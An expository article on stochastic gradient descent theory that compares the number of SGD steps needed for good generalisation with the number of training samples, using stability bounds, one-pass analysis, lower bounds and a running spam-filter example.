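# How Many SGD Steps Good Generalisation Takes, Compared with the Number of Samples

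## Steps, samples and the error on new data

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard algorithm for fitting machine-learning models to data. It starts from some initial parameters and changes them by many small updates, each of which uses one training example or a handful of them. Two numbers describe a run: n, the number of independent training examples available, and T, the number of updates. Collecting data makes n expensive, and computing makes T expensive. Learning theory has a good deal to say about how the two relate, and in particular about how large T has to be before the model does about as well on new data as n examples permit. The answer depends on the kind of problem. For some it is of order n, for others the best general guarantee takes order n^2, and in certain regression problems it is a power of n that depends on the data. ("Of order n" means n up to a constant factor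 that does not change as n grows.)

### A classifier trained on 10,000 emails

Suppose we train a spam filter on n = 10,000 labelled emails. Each email is described by a vector x of length at most 1, and its label y is +1 for spam and −1 otherwise. The filter is a linear classifier with parameter vector w, and it predicts the sign of the inner product ⟨w, x⟩. Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly w does on one example z = (x, y). A common choice is the logistic loss, f(w; z) = log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)), which is near zero when the classifier is right by a wide margin and grows roughly linearly as it becomes wrong by a wider margin.

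At step t, SGD picks one example z_i and moves the parameters a little way against the gradient of the loss on that example:

`w_(t+1) = w_t − η ∇f(w_t; z_i)`

Here η > 0 is the step size. For the logistic loss, the update adds a multiple of x to w if the email is spam and subtracts a multiple of x if it is not. The multiple is tiny when the filter already classifies that email correctly and confidently. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) describes the two usual ways to choose the example. With-replacement SGD draws one uniformly at random from the training set at every step. The other way is to shuffle the examples once and cycle through them in that order. One-pass SGD uses each example exactly once and then stops, so T = n.

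What the owner of the filter cares about is the population risk F(w), the average loss on new emails from the same source. That average is out of reach, so training works with the empirical risk F_S(w), the average loss on the n examples in the training set S:

`F(w) = E f(w; z)        F_S(w) = (1/n) Σ f(w; z_i)`

Here w★ is the model in the class with the lowest population risk. The excess risk of a trained model w_T is F(w_T) − F(w★). This difference excludes the errors that even the best linear filter would make, which no amount of data or training can remove.

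The statistical rate is the smallest worst-case excess risk that any method can reach with n examples, however much computation it uses. For convex losses with bounded gradients, it is of order 1/sqrt(n). Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) cite this lower bound as the benchmark for their own guarantees in *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*. With constants included, the rate is LD/sqrt(n), where L is an upper bound on the length of the gradients and D is the distance from the starting point to w★. If L and D are both 1, the rate for the filter is 0.01, and halving it would take four times as many emails. If every loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at least as fast as some fixed quadratic, Chewi (2026) shows in *Lectures on Optimization* that the excess risk can fall like 1/n. Everything below about 1/sqrt(n) would then have to be reworked.

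### Steps, gradient evaluations and passes

People often measure training time in steps, gradient evaluations or passes, which are not interchangeable. A step is one update of the parameters. A gradient evaluation is one computation of the gradient of the loss on one example, and it is the better measure of work. A pass, or epoch, uses each of the n training examples once, so it takes n gradient evaluations. SGD with single examples takes one gradient evaluation per step. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) averages the gradient over the whole training set before every update, so each step takes n evaluations, or 10,000 when n = 10,000.

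| Run | Steps | Gradient evaluations | Same work in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, n^(2/3) steps | 464 | 464 | 0.05 |
| SGD, n steps | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| SGD, n^2 steps | 100 million | 100 million | 10,000 |
| Full-batch GD, sqrt(n) steps | 100 | 1 million | 100 |
| Full-batch GD, n steps | 10,000 | 100 million | 10,000 |

So n steps of full-batch GD take as many gradient evaluations as n^2 steps of SGD, and a theorem that gives "n iterations" for each describes very different amounts of computation. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) illustrates the effect of redundant data with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller one. Each full-batch step then takes ten times as much computation and gives exactly the same update, while SGD is unaffected. The paper also compares SGD with a full-batch method on a text-classification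 dataset, plotting training loss against gradient evaluations for the first ten passes. SGD was far ahead, but it made most of its progress in the first pass or two and then slowed sharply, and finding a good step size took several trial runs. With more passes, the full-batch method would have overtaken it on training loss.

SGD that samples with replacement can reuse some examples before it has seen others. After 10,000 random draws from 10,000 emails, it has done as much computation as one full pass, but about 3,700 of the emails have never come up and others have come up several times.

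### Splitting the excess risk in two

Add and subtract the empirical risk of the trained model, and take expectations over the random training set and SGD's random draws. The result is an exact identity:

`E[F(w_T)] − F(w★) = E[F(w_T) − F_S(w_T)] + E[F_S(w_T) − F_S(w★)]`

The decomposition uses only the fact that E[F_S(w★)] = F(w★), which holds because w★ does not depend on the training set. The first term on the right is the generalisation gap, which is how much worse the trained model does on new data than on its training data. The second is the optimisation error, which is how far the trained model's training loss lies above that of the comparison model w★.

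To illustrate how the terms trade off, suppose the best filter, w★, has a loss of 0.500. After a short run, the trained filter averages 0.507 on the training emails and 0.515 on new ones, so its excess risk of 0.015 consists of a gap of 0.008 and an optimisation error of 0.007. After a longer run, the losses are 0.497 and 0.512, so the gap has grown to 0.015 and the optimisation error has fallen to −0.003. The optimisation error can be negative because a model that has adapted to these particular 10,000 emails can have a lower loss on them than w★. Hardt and colleagues instead measure optimisation error from the lowest achievable training loss, which keeps it non-negative. An upper bound on their version is also an upper bound on this one.

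Before the first step, the parameters do not depend on the training set, so the expected gap is zero. Each step then fits the parameters more closely to one email, including accidental details of its wording. In SGD with replacement, the chance that a given email has influenced the parameters after T steps is at most T/n, or 1% after 100 steps. After 50,000 steps, the run has used each email five times on average. Meanwhile, the training loss tends to fall. This is the reasoning behind early stopping, the common practice of halting before the training loss reaches its minimum because the loss on new data is often lower at that earlier point.

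For the email filter, though, the gap cannot grow without limit. Amir, Livni and Srebro (2022), in *Thinking Outside the Ball*, recall a classical bound for linear predictors whose weights stay in a ball of radius B. It states that the expected value of the largest gap anywhere in the ball is at most 2LB/sqrt(n). With L = B = 1 that is 0.02, however long the training lasts. An SGD run that keeps its weights in the ball therefore needs only enough steps to bring the optimisation error down to the same order. This makes the filter an easy case, useful for illustration. The hard cases are convex losses without this linear form, usually with a very large number of parameters, for which no bound of this kind holds over the whole ball.

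### Convex, Lipschitz and smooth losses

Most theorems on the subject assume some combination of three properties of the loss as a function of the parameters.

A loss f is convex if its graph lies on or above all its tangent planes: f(v) ≥ f(w) + ⟨∇f(w), v − w⟩ for all v and w. The value and gradient at any one point therefore give a lower bound on the loss everywhere, so any local minimum is a global one.

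A loss is L-Lipschitz if |f(v) − f(w)| ≤ L‖v − w‖, which for a differentiable loss means that no gradient is longer than L. An SGD step on one example then moves the parameters by at most ηL, where η is the step size.

A loss f is β-smooth if ‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖ ≤ β‖v − w‖ for all v and w. This limits the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its gradient can change, whereas the Lipschitz property limits how large the gradient can be.

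For emails of length at most 1, the logistic loss has all three properties, with L = 1 and β = 1/4. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), which support vector machines use, is convex and 1-Lipschitz, but it is nonsmooth because it has a corner at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1, where the gradient jumps from −yx to zero. (At the corner SGD uses a subgradient, the slope of any plane that touches the graph there and stays below it.) The squared loss, (⟨w, x⟩ − y)^2, is smooth, but its gradients grow without limit as w grows, so it is Lipschitz only if w is bounded, as Lei and Ying (2020) point out in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Smoothness matters here because it separates the convex problems where reusing data is known to be harmless from those where it can do damage.

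### Stability bounds the gap

To control the generalisation gap without a bound over all possible models, one can look at the algorithm. Algorithmic stability measures how little the trained model changes when somebody replaces one training example. Let A(S) be the model that a possibly random algorithm A produces from training set S. The algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets S and S′ of size n that differ in one example, and for any test example z,

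`E_A[f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)] ≤ ε`

where the expectation is over the algorithm's own random choices. For the filter, ε = 0.01 would mean that swapping one email out of 10,000 changes the expected loss on any email whatever by at most 0.01.

The link to generalisation takes two lines. Draw a fresh example z′_i for each i, and let S(i) be the training set S with z_i replaced by z′_i. Then

`E[F_S(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S); z_i) = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S(i)); z′_i)`

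`E[F(A(S))] = (1/n) Σ E f(A(S); z′_i)`

The first line holds because z_i and z′_i come from the same distribution, so swapping them doesn't change the expectation. The second holds because the model A(S) was not trained on z′_i, so its expected loss on z′_i is the population risk. Subtracting one line from the other leaves terms that each compare, on the same example, the losses of two models whose training sets differ in one example. Stability limits each difference to ε, so the expected generalisation gap is at most ε in absolute value.

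Every step in that argument is an equality except the last, which replaces an average over examples with the worst case. That step can make the bound loose, so an algorithm may have a small gap without being uniformly stable. The result also concerns averages over training sets, so it gives little information about the gap for an unlucky one.

For an L-Lipschitz loss, the losses of the two parameter vectors differ by at most L times the distance between them, so it is enough to show that the vectors end up close together. A stability proof for SGD compares two runs that make the same random draws on training sets differing in one email. The runs have identical parameters until they draw that email, which happens with probability 1/n at each step. How later steps change the distance depends on the loss. Hardt and colleagues also ran this comparison on neural networks, using the same random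 seed and swapping one training example, and found that the distance between the parameters and the generalisation gap tended to rise together.

### Computing time as a limit alongside data

Classical learning theory focused on the number of examples and mostly ignored computing time. Work that considers both usually starts from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2008), which points out that the empirical risk only approximates the population risk, so there is little point in minimising it very precisely. Bottou and Bousquet set limits on both the number of examples and the computing time, and split the excess error into three parts: approximation error from the limits of the model class, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimisation error from stopping early. They call a problem small-scale if the examples run out first, and large-scale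 if the time does.

In the large-scale case, Bottou and Bousquet compared four algorithms on convex, twice-differentiable losses with curvature at the minimum. Full-batch GD reaches an accuracy ρ on the training loss in a number of steps proportional to log(1/ρ), but each step requires n gradient evaluations. SGD takes a number of steps proportional to 1/ρ, and the leading term of that count does not depend on n. SGD can therefore process more examples in a fixed time, which outweighs its poor accuracy as an optimiser. They concluded that stochastic algorithms generalise best "despite being the worst optimization algorithms".

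In their large-scale setting, we choose how many examples to use. Here, n is fixed, and we want the smallest number of steps T that gets the full benefit of those n examples. This is a small-scale problem in their sense, except that computing time still matters.

### What "no added cost" can mean

Start with optimisation alone. For a convex L-Lipschitz loss, a classical analysis bounds the optimisation error of SGD after T steps, for the average of the parameter vectors along the way, by

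`D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2`

The first term comes from the distance still to cover, and the second comes from the noise of using one example at a time. The best step size, η = D/(L·sqrt(T)), makes the sum LD/sqrt(T). The statistical rate is LD/sqrt(n), so reducing the optimisation error below that level gains little. Reaching that level takes T = n steps. For the filter, this means 10,000 steps with η = 0.01.

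Generalisation can require more steps because of the step size. If the gap after n such steps is larger than 1/sqrt(n), the natural remedy is to take smaller steps, so that each example affects the model less. But halving η doubles the first term of the bound, and T must then double to bring it back down. For the hinge loss and other nonsmooth convex losses, Lei and Ying's guarantee reaches the statistical rate after order n^2 steps, or 100 million for the filter. That is an upper bound on the number of steps SGD needs, and a particular problem may need far fewer, as the filter does.

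About n iterations of full-batch descent are enough if the gap between training error and error on new data is of order 1/sqrt(n) at whatever model the optimiser returns. Chewi argues that the statistical error is already LD/sqrt(n), so one need only optimise to that accuracy, which takes about n iterations. This works for linear predictors, but Chewi states it for Lipschitz losses in general, which is too broad. As Amir and colleagues note, in general convex problems a model can minimise the empirical risk within the allowed ball and still do badly on new data.

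For a given class of losses and way of drawing examples, the question is how the smallest sufficient number of steps T depends on the number of samples n. T is sufficient if some choice of step size brings the expected excess risk to within a constant factor of the statistical rate for every data distribution in the class. A convergence proof shows that some T is enough, but showing that it is necessary takes a lower bound, usually a specially built distribution on which shorter runs fail. For one-pass SGD on a convex Lipschitz loss, the answer is T = n, because every step uses fresh data, but the question is harder when SGD reuses examples.

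Researchers sometimes report that generalisation requires no extra steps, which can mean two things. In the weaker sense, the bounds on population error and optimisation error after T steps have the same order. The stronger sense also requires that order to be the statistical rate, 1/sqrt(n). The weaker sense is easy to satisfy by stopping early. A single step is enough, since the model has barely begun to fit the data and both bounds are large. A guarantee that reaches 1/sqrt(n) only after n^2 steps achieves the statistical rate but satisfies neither sense, because n^2 steps with a step size chosen for optimisation would reduce the optimisation error to 1/n.

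Lei (2022), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, gives a result that satisfies the weaker reading but not the stronger one. For convex nonsmooth losses, with-replacement SGD reaches an excess risk of order n^(−1/3) after order n^(2/3) steps, which matches the optimisation bound for that many steps. Lei describes this as "no additional cost by going from optimization to generalization", but also acknowledges that rates of this kind are suboptimal. Ignoring constants, 10,000 emails would give an excess risk of about 0.046 after 464 steps, compared with a statistical rate of 0.01. To reach 0.01 this way, the filter's owner would have to label a million emails and run 10,000 steps, the same number of steps that optimisation alone requires.

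## One pass over the data with a convex loss

One pass over n fresh samples is the easiest case to analyse. For a convex Lipschitz loss, n steps of single-example SGD are enough to reach the statistical rate. At least order n steps are also necessary, because a shorter run leaves too much of the data unused. The proof that one pass is enough takes only a few lines and doesn't use the training loss.

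### Why n steps are enough

Let z_1, ..., z_n be the training examples in the order in which SGD uses them. Step t is

`w_(t+1) = w_t − η g_t,   where g_t = ∇f(w_t; z_t)`

The parameters w_t depend on the first t − 1 examples and on nothing else. The example z_t is therefore independent of w_t, and averaging over its possible values gives

`E[g_t | w_t] = ∇F(w_t)`

g_t is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. When the spam filter reaches its 5,001st email, its weights depend only on the first 5,000, so this email is as good a test as one that arrives after the filter goes into use. Chewi therefore treats one-pass SGD as a way to minimise the population risk F directly, even though nobody can compute it.

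The standard proof, which Koren, in *Beyond Online-to-Batch*, sets out line by line, tracks the squared distance from the parameters to the best model w★. Expanding the square gives

`‖w_(t+1) − w★‖² = ‖w_t − w★‖² − 2η⟨g_t, w_t − w★⟩ + η²‖g_t‖²`

The last term is at most η²L², because no gradient is longer than L. Now solve for the inner product and average over all n steps. The distances cancel in pairs, apart from the first, which is D², and the last, which has a minus sign and can go. What remains is

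`(1/n) Σ ⟨g_t, w_t − w★⟩ ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2`

Nothing so far involves probability. The inequality holds for any sequence of examples, even one that an adversary picks to do harm.

Fresh examples come in when we take expectations. Since g_t averages to ∇F(w_t), the expected inner product equals E⟨∇F(w_t), w_t − w★⟩, and because F is convex this is at least E[F(w_t) − F(w★)]. Finally, let SGD return the average w̄ of w_1, ..., w_n. For a convex F, the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks, so

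`E[F(w̄)] − F(w★) ≤ D²/(2ηn) + ηL²/2`

The right-hand side is the classical optimisation bound with T = n, but the left-hand side is now the excess risk on new data. With the same step size as before, η = D/(L·sqrt(n)), the excess risk is therefore at most LD/sqrt(n).

For the filter, with η = 0.01, each term is 0.005 and the bound is 0.01. Doubling or halving the step size raises the bound only to 0.0125, but making the step size ten times larger or smaller raises it to about 0.05.

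The proof requires the population risk F to be convex, but the loss on each example doesn't have to be convex or differentiable everywhere. The number of parameters does not appear in the proof. If the parameters have to stay inside a ball that contains w★, SGD can project them back after each step and the proof still holds, because projection never moves them further from w★.

This guarantee is an average over training sets, but a similar one holds for nearly all training sets. *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables* (Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026) collects the known results for convex Lipschitz losses on a ball of radius R. To get within ε of the best risk with probability 1 − δ, SGD needs of order (R²/ε²)·log(1/δ) examples, and no algorithm can improve on that order. Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about three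 times as many examples.

### No method does better by more than a constant factor

Arkadi Nemirovski and David Yudin proved the matching lower bound in 1983. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010) restate it in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*. Any method that makes T noisy gradient queries has an error of at least order 1/sqrt(T) on some convex Lipschitz problem. They add that such bounds hold even if each query reveals an entire random loss function instead of one gradient. Each query then amounts to a complete training example, so more computation on the same data cannot overcome the limit.

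*Necessary and Sufficient Geometries for Gradient Methods* (Levy and Duchi, 2019) uses a biased coin to prove a version with an explicit constant. Each toss x is +1 or −1. One side has probability (1 + δ)/2 and the other (1 − δ)/2, but the learner doesn't know which is which. After seeing n tosses, the learner picks a number θ between −1 and 1 and incurs a loss of |θ − x| on a new toss. If +1 is likelier, the population risk is 1 − δθ, so the best choice is θ = 1 and the excess risk is δ(1 − θ). If −1 is likelier, the excess risk is δ(1 + θ). The two excess risks add up to 2δ, so every θ has an excess risk of at least δ for one of the two coins.

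The learner therefore has to work out which coin it is. Take n = 10,000 and δ = 1/sqrt(6n), or about 0.004. One coin produces about 5,020 results of +1 on average and the other about 4,980, while chance alone shifts the count by about 50. If the coin is equally likely to be either one, any rule for telling them apart is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The worst-case excess risk is therefore at least δ/4, which is

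`1/(4·sqrt(6n))`

or about 0.001. One-pass SGD starting from θ = 0 guarantees 0.01. The two figures differ by a factor of about ten, and this factor stays the same however large n becomes. The hard problem has a single parameter, while the guarantee for SGD is the same for a million, so in the worst case extra parameters do not change the rate.

### Fewer than order n steps leave samples unused

After T steps, single-example SGD has seen at most T distinct examples, whether it draws them with or without replacement. The other n − T or more might as well not exist. The coin argument then applies with T in place of n, and the worst-case excess risk is at least 1/(4·sqrt(6T)). For this to be within a factor c of 1/sqrt(n), we need

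`T ≥ n/(96c²)`

which is of order n. The constant is weak. With c = 1 and n = 10,000, the inequality rules out only runs of fewer than about 104 steps. But it does show how T must grow: in the worst case, a training set 100 times as large needs of order 100 times as many steps before SGD gets the full benefit of it. The upper bound follows the same pattern. If the filter's owner stops after 2,500 emails, the guarantee is 0.02 instead of 0.01, exactly as if the other 7,500 had never been labelled.

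This lower bound is for the worst case in the class of problems, and SGD can need fewer steps on an easy one. For example, if the coin always lands the same way up, one toss is enough to learn which way. The bound also applies to the number of gradient evaluations rather than updates. An update that averages over b examples can use up to b new ones, so T such updates can use up to bT examples, and full-batch GD uses the whole training set in its first step.

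For convex Lipschitz losses, then, the smallest sufficient number of single-example steps is of order n. One pass also has no added cost in the stronger sense, since n is also the number of steps that the classical analysis requires for optimisation alone. If an algorithm needs many more steps on this class of losses, the cause is the way it reuses data, or a loose analysis, and not the difficulty of the problem. (In narrower classes the statistical rate can be better than 1/sqrt(n), and for some least-squares problems one pass is too short to reach it.)

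### Strongly convex losses

Strong convexity improves the rate without changing the number of steps. If F is α-strongly convex, it lies above each of its tangent planes by at least (α/2)‖v − w‖², and the expectation step of the proof gains a helpful term:

`E[F(w_t) − F(w★)] ≤ E⟨g_t, w_t − w★⟩ − (α/2) E‖w_t − w★‖²`

If the step size shrinks as η_t = 2/(α(t + 1)) and SGD returns a weighted average in which w_t has weight proportional to t, the extra term cancels the distances from earlier steps, including the initial distance D. The excess risk is then at most 2L²/(α(n + 1)). With L = 1, α = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is 0.002, one fifth of the bound without strong convexity. Chewi obtains a bound of the same order, L²/(αn), and notes that a constant step size would add a logarithmic factor.

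A strongly convex loss cannot be Lipschitz on the whole space, because its gradients grow with distance, so SGD has to keep the parameters in a bounded set. The 1/n guarantee is tighter than the 1/sqrt(n) guarantee only if α exceeds 2L/(D·sqrt(n)), or 0.02 for the filter's numbers. Agarwal and colleagues found the same kind of transition for parameters in a box, where their lower bound for large n is the smaller of a term of order 1/(αn) and a term of order 1/sqrt(n). Since T steps still use at most T examples, reaching the 1/n rate again takes on the order of n steps.

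### Low training error does not explain the result

For convex losses in general, one pass of SGD can fit the training data poorly, and a good fit to the training data does not always carry over to new data. A good training fit therefore does not explain in general why one pass generalises well.

First, a model that fits the training data perfectly may still have high population risk. A variant of an example that Koren reviews shows this. Each training example z is a list of d random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the loss is the sum of z(i)·w(i)² over the coordinates i. This loss is convex, and Lipschitz on the unit ball. If d is at least 2^n, there is a better-than-even chance that some coordinate k is 0 in every training example. A model that puts weight 1 on coordinate k and 0 elsewhere then has zero training loss, the lowest possible, but a population risk of 1/2. The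 model w = 0 has zero training loss and zero population risk, and SGD that starts there stays there.

An exponential number of parameters is not essential to this effect. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, studied how many examples it takes before every model that minimises the training loss does well on new data. Vitaly Feldman had shown that at least order d/ε + 1/ε² are necessary on the unit ball, and Carmon and colleagues proved that this is also enough, up to logarithmic factors. Cheng and colleagues set this beside the requirement for uniform convergence, meaning that training loss and population risk are close for all models in the ball at once. Take a million parameters and ε = 0.01, and ignore constants and logarithms:

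| What has to hold | Order of examples needed | d = 1 million, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD is within ε of the best risk | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Every minimiser of the training loss is within ε | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
| Training loss and population risk agree to within ε everywhere | d/ε² | 10 billion |

Second, one-pass SGD may not fit the training data at all. Koren, Livni and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, constructed a convex Lipschitz problem on which one pass with step size η leaves the training loss above its minimum by at least order

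`min{η·sqrt(n), 1/(η·sqrt(n))}`

At the usual step size, η = 1/sqrt(n), this stays constant as n grows, although the excess risk on new data still falls like 1/sqrt(n).

The examples are again long lists of bits, but now a 1 is very rare. The main part of the loss is the length of the weight vector restricted to the coordinates where the example z is 1. A second part makes SGD record, in some spare coordinates, which coordinates have been 1 in every example so far, and then pushes the weights along one of them. With enough coordinates, such a coordinate exists at every step, however rare the 1s are. Each push raises the loss on all the earlier examples. Later examples almost certainly have a 0 there, so no later gradient reverses the push. After n steps, SGD has moved a distance η along each of n different coordinates. The number of these coordinates on which an example has a 1 falls from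 nearly all for the first example to almost none for the last, so the average training loss is about (2/3)·η·sqrt(n). For n = 10,000 and η = 0.01 that is about 0.67, while w = 0 has a training loss of about zero. A new example almost never has a 1 on any of these coordinates, so its loss is also close to zero.

The example is artificial in two ways. The population risk is close to zero over the whole ball, so any point in it performs well on new data. The proof also uses at least 2^(4n log n) coordinates, a number with more than 100,000 digits when n = 10,000. *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni, 2025) removes the second limitation. It gives a construction in a dimension of order n log n where, with probability at least 1/2, the training loss is of order η·sqrt(n) above the minimum (up to a constant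 cap). For 10,000 examples this takes between 100 and 200 million parameters, which is not unusual for a modern model. In this construction, SGD stays at zero for the first n/16 examples and then moves in a direction that increases the loss on all of those examples but on none of the later ones. The dimension cannot be much smaller than n, because uniform convergence would then keep the training loss close to the population risk.

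For the same reason, this cannot happen to the email filter if its weights stay in the unit ball. Its expected generalisation gap is at most 0.02 in either direction, and its excess risk after one pass is at most 0.01, so its training loss is on average at most 0.03 above that of w★.

If the loss on each example is convex, any large difference is in the harmless direction, with the training loss above the loss on new data. Koren and colleagues proved that the lowest achievable training loss is, on average, at most 4LD/sqrt(n) below the training loss of w★, where D is now the diameter of the allowed set. One-pass SGD cannot go below that minimum, and its population risk is at most LD/sqrt(n) above that of w★. Its loss on new data therefore exceeds its training loss by at most 5LD/sqrt(n) on average. This bound can fail if only the population risk is convex. For that case, Koren and colleagues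 found a problem where the loss on new data exceeds the training loss by a constant, although the one-pass guarantee still holds.

Trying to lower the training loss can even be counterproductive. Koren and colleagues showed that, on the hardest problems, a single pass cannot bring the training loss closer to its minimum than order n^(−1/4), or about 0.1 for 10,000 examples, whatever the step size. Their matching upper bound uses a step size of n^(−3/4), which is 0.001 here. With that step size, the guarantee for new data is about 0.05, five times worse than with the usual step size of 0.01.

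In the bit-list example, the generalisation gap is about −0.67 and the optimisation error about +0.67. They almost cancel, but a proof that bounds the size of each separately can never give a bound below a constant. Neither uniform convergence nor algorithmic stability can therefore explain one-pass SGD in general. The one-pass proof avoids this problem by bounding the population risk directly, which works only while each example is new. At step n + 1, SGD must reuse an example that has already influenced the parameters, so its gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of ∇F. Any guarantee for later steps needs a different argument, and for some nonsmooth losses a second pass at the same step size undoes the first pass's reduction in population risk.

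## Smooth convex losses: about n steps, even when examples are reused

For smooth convex losses, a proof based on algorithmic stability can replace the one-pass proof when SGD reuses examples. It guarantees the statistical rate after order n steps, as with fresh data, and the guarantee still holds after any number of further passes if the step size shrinks to compensate. Hardt and colleagues proved this for SGD that samples with replacement, and almost the same proof works when SGD cycles through a shuffled training set.

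### Two runs that differ in one email

Take two training sets of 10,000 emails that differ only in email number 17. Run SGD on both, with the same starting point, step size and random draws, and let d_t be the distance between the two parameter vectors at step t. Whenever SGD draws any email other than number 17, both runs take a gradient step on the same loss f, but from different points v and w. The squared distance after such a shared step is

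`‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨∇f(v) − ∇f(w), v − w⟩ + η²‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖²`

For a convex β-smooth loss, a standard inequality called co-coercivity states that the inner product is at least (1/β)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖². The last two terms therefore add up to at most

`−η(2/β − η)‖∇f(v) − ∇f(w)‖²`

which is never positive if η ≤ 2/β. A shared step cannot push the runs apart. For the logistic loss, with β = 1/4, this holds for every step size up to 8, far above the 0.01 that the filter uses.

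A parabola shows why smoothness matters. If f(w) = (β/2)w², a step multiplies every w by 1 − ηβ, so it multiplies the distance between two points by at most 1. With f(w) = |w|, two points just either side of zero jump past each other and land almost 2η apart. (For nonsmooth losses, jumps like this add a term of order η·sqrt(T) to the stability bound.)

That leaves the steps on which SGD draws email 17. The two runs then follow different gradients, each no longer than L, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL. This happens with probability 1/n, and so

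`E[d_(t+1)] ≤ E[d_t] + 2ηL/n`

After T steps the expected distance is at most 2ηLT/n. Multiplying by L turns distance into loss, so the expected generalisation gap is at most

`2L²ηT/n`

In 10,000 steps with η = 0.01, SGD draws email 17 once on average, and the bound on the gap is 0.02. If SGD returns the average of its parameter vectors instead of the last one, the bound falls to L²ηT/n, or 0.01, because the distance starts at zero and grows during the run.

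How SGD picks examples hardly affects the calculation. With a shuffled training set, email 17 comes up exactly once per pass. An update that averages over b emails is b times as likely to include it, but gives it only 1/b of the weight. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2018) therefore applies the argument to variants of gradient descent with any batch size and several passes. It also notes that projecting the parameters back into a convex set never increases distances.

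If every loss is also α-strongly convex and η ≤ 1/β, a shared step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ηα. Earlier differences therefore fade as new ones are added, and Hardt and colleagues bound the gap by 2L²/(αn) for any number of steps. With α = 0.1, the bound is 0.002. Practitioners often create strong convexity by adding a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. With λ = 0.01 and weights in the unit ball, the filter's gap stays below about 0.02 however long training lasts, and the penalty adds at most λD²/2, or 0.005, to the excess risk.

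### Balancing the gap against the optimisation error

Without strong convexity, the gap bound keeps growing with T, so the step size has to hold it down. Adding the classical optimisation bound gives a bound on the excess risk of the averaged parameters:

`D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 + L²ηT/n`

The first and last terms depend on η and T only through their product ηT, which *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Teng and Zhang, 2023) calls the training horizon. If ηT is too small, SGD has not moved far enough towards w★, and if it is too large, single examples have too much influence. The two terms are equal at ηT = (D/L)·sqrt(n/2), where both are of order 1/sqrt(n), so the horizon should be of order sqrt(n).

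With ηT fixed at order sqrt(n), the step size is of order sqrt(n)/T, and so is the middle term, the gradient noise. Bringing it down to 1/sqrt(n) takes T of order n. The minimum number of steps therefore comes from optimisation, and the gap only limits how large the steps may be. For n = 10,000 and L = D = 1:

| Steps T | Step size η | Horizon ηT | Distance term | Noise term | Gap term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
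| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.065 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0155 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.1055 |

Ten passes with η = 0.001 give the same order of risk as one pass's worth of steps with η = 0.01. They take ten times the computation and lower the risk bound by less than a quarter. Ten passes with η = 0.01 raise the bound fivefold.

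Hardt and colleagues work out the best step size for each T, which makes the total

`(LD/sqrt(n)) · sqrt((n + 2T)/T)`

This is 0.0173 after 10,000 steps and 0.0145 after 100,000, and it never falls below 0.0141. One pass over fresh examples guarantees 0.01, so reusing examples does not improve the guarantee in this worst-case comparison. The multi-pass bound starts from the lowest achievable training loss, which is on average no higher than the risk of w★. When that loss is well below the risk of w★, the multi-pass guarantee is better than these figures suggest.

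Order n steps are also necessary. In the biased-coin problem, the loss |θ − x| equals 1 − xθ for θ between −1 and 1. This is linear in θ and therefore smooth, so the 1/sqrt(n) limit and the need for order n steps still apply. Smoothness makes it safe to reuse examples but doesn't reduce the number of steps needed in the worst case. SGD on smooth convex losses needs no extra steps in the stronger sense.

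A step size tuned only for training loss gives a weaker guarantee after the first pass. With η = D/(L·sqrt(T)), the gap term becomes LD·sqrt(T)/n. That is 0.01 after 10,000 steps, 0.032 after 100,000 and 1 after 100 million. (For the email filter with weights in the unit ball, the earlier bound of 0.02 still applies.)

### Longer training can cause real overfitting

A simple loss shows that the growth of the gap term is not a defect of the proof. *Select without Fear* (2023) uses, for its own lower bound, a smooth Lipschitz loss that is linear in all but one of its d coordinates. Each example gives each of these linear coordinates a slope of +L/sqrt(d) or −L/sqrt(d), with equal probability. For the linear part alone, the average slope on new data is zero, so the population risk is the same everywhere. In a training set the slopes do not quite cancel, and SGD follows the remaining slope downhill.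 After T steps the expected training loss has fallen by almost exactly L²ηT/n, which is half of Hardt and colleagues' bound for the last parameter vector.

That gap does no harm, since the population risk never changes. Zhang and colleagues proved that longer training can also raise the excess risk itself. For every step size and number of steps, they found a smooth convex loss with a single parameter on which with-replacement SGD has an excess risk of at least order

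`1/(ηT) + ηT/n`

This matches the upper bound apart from the noise term.

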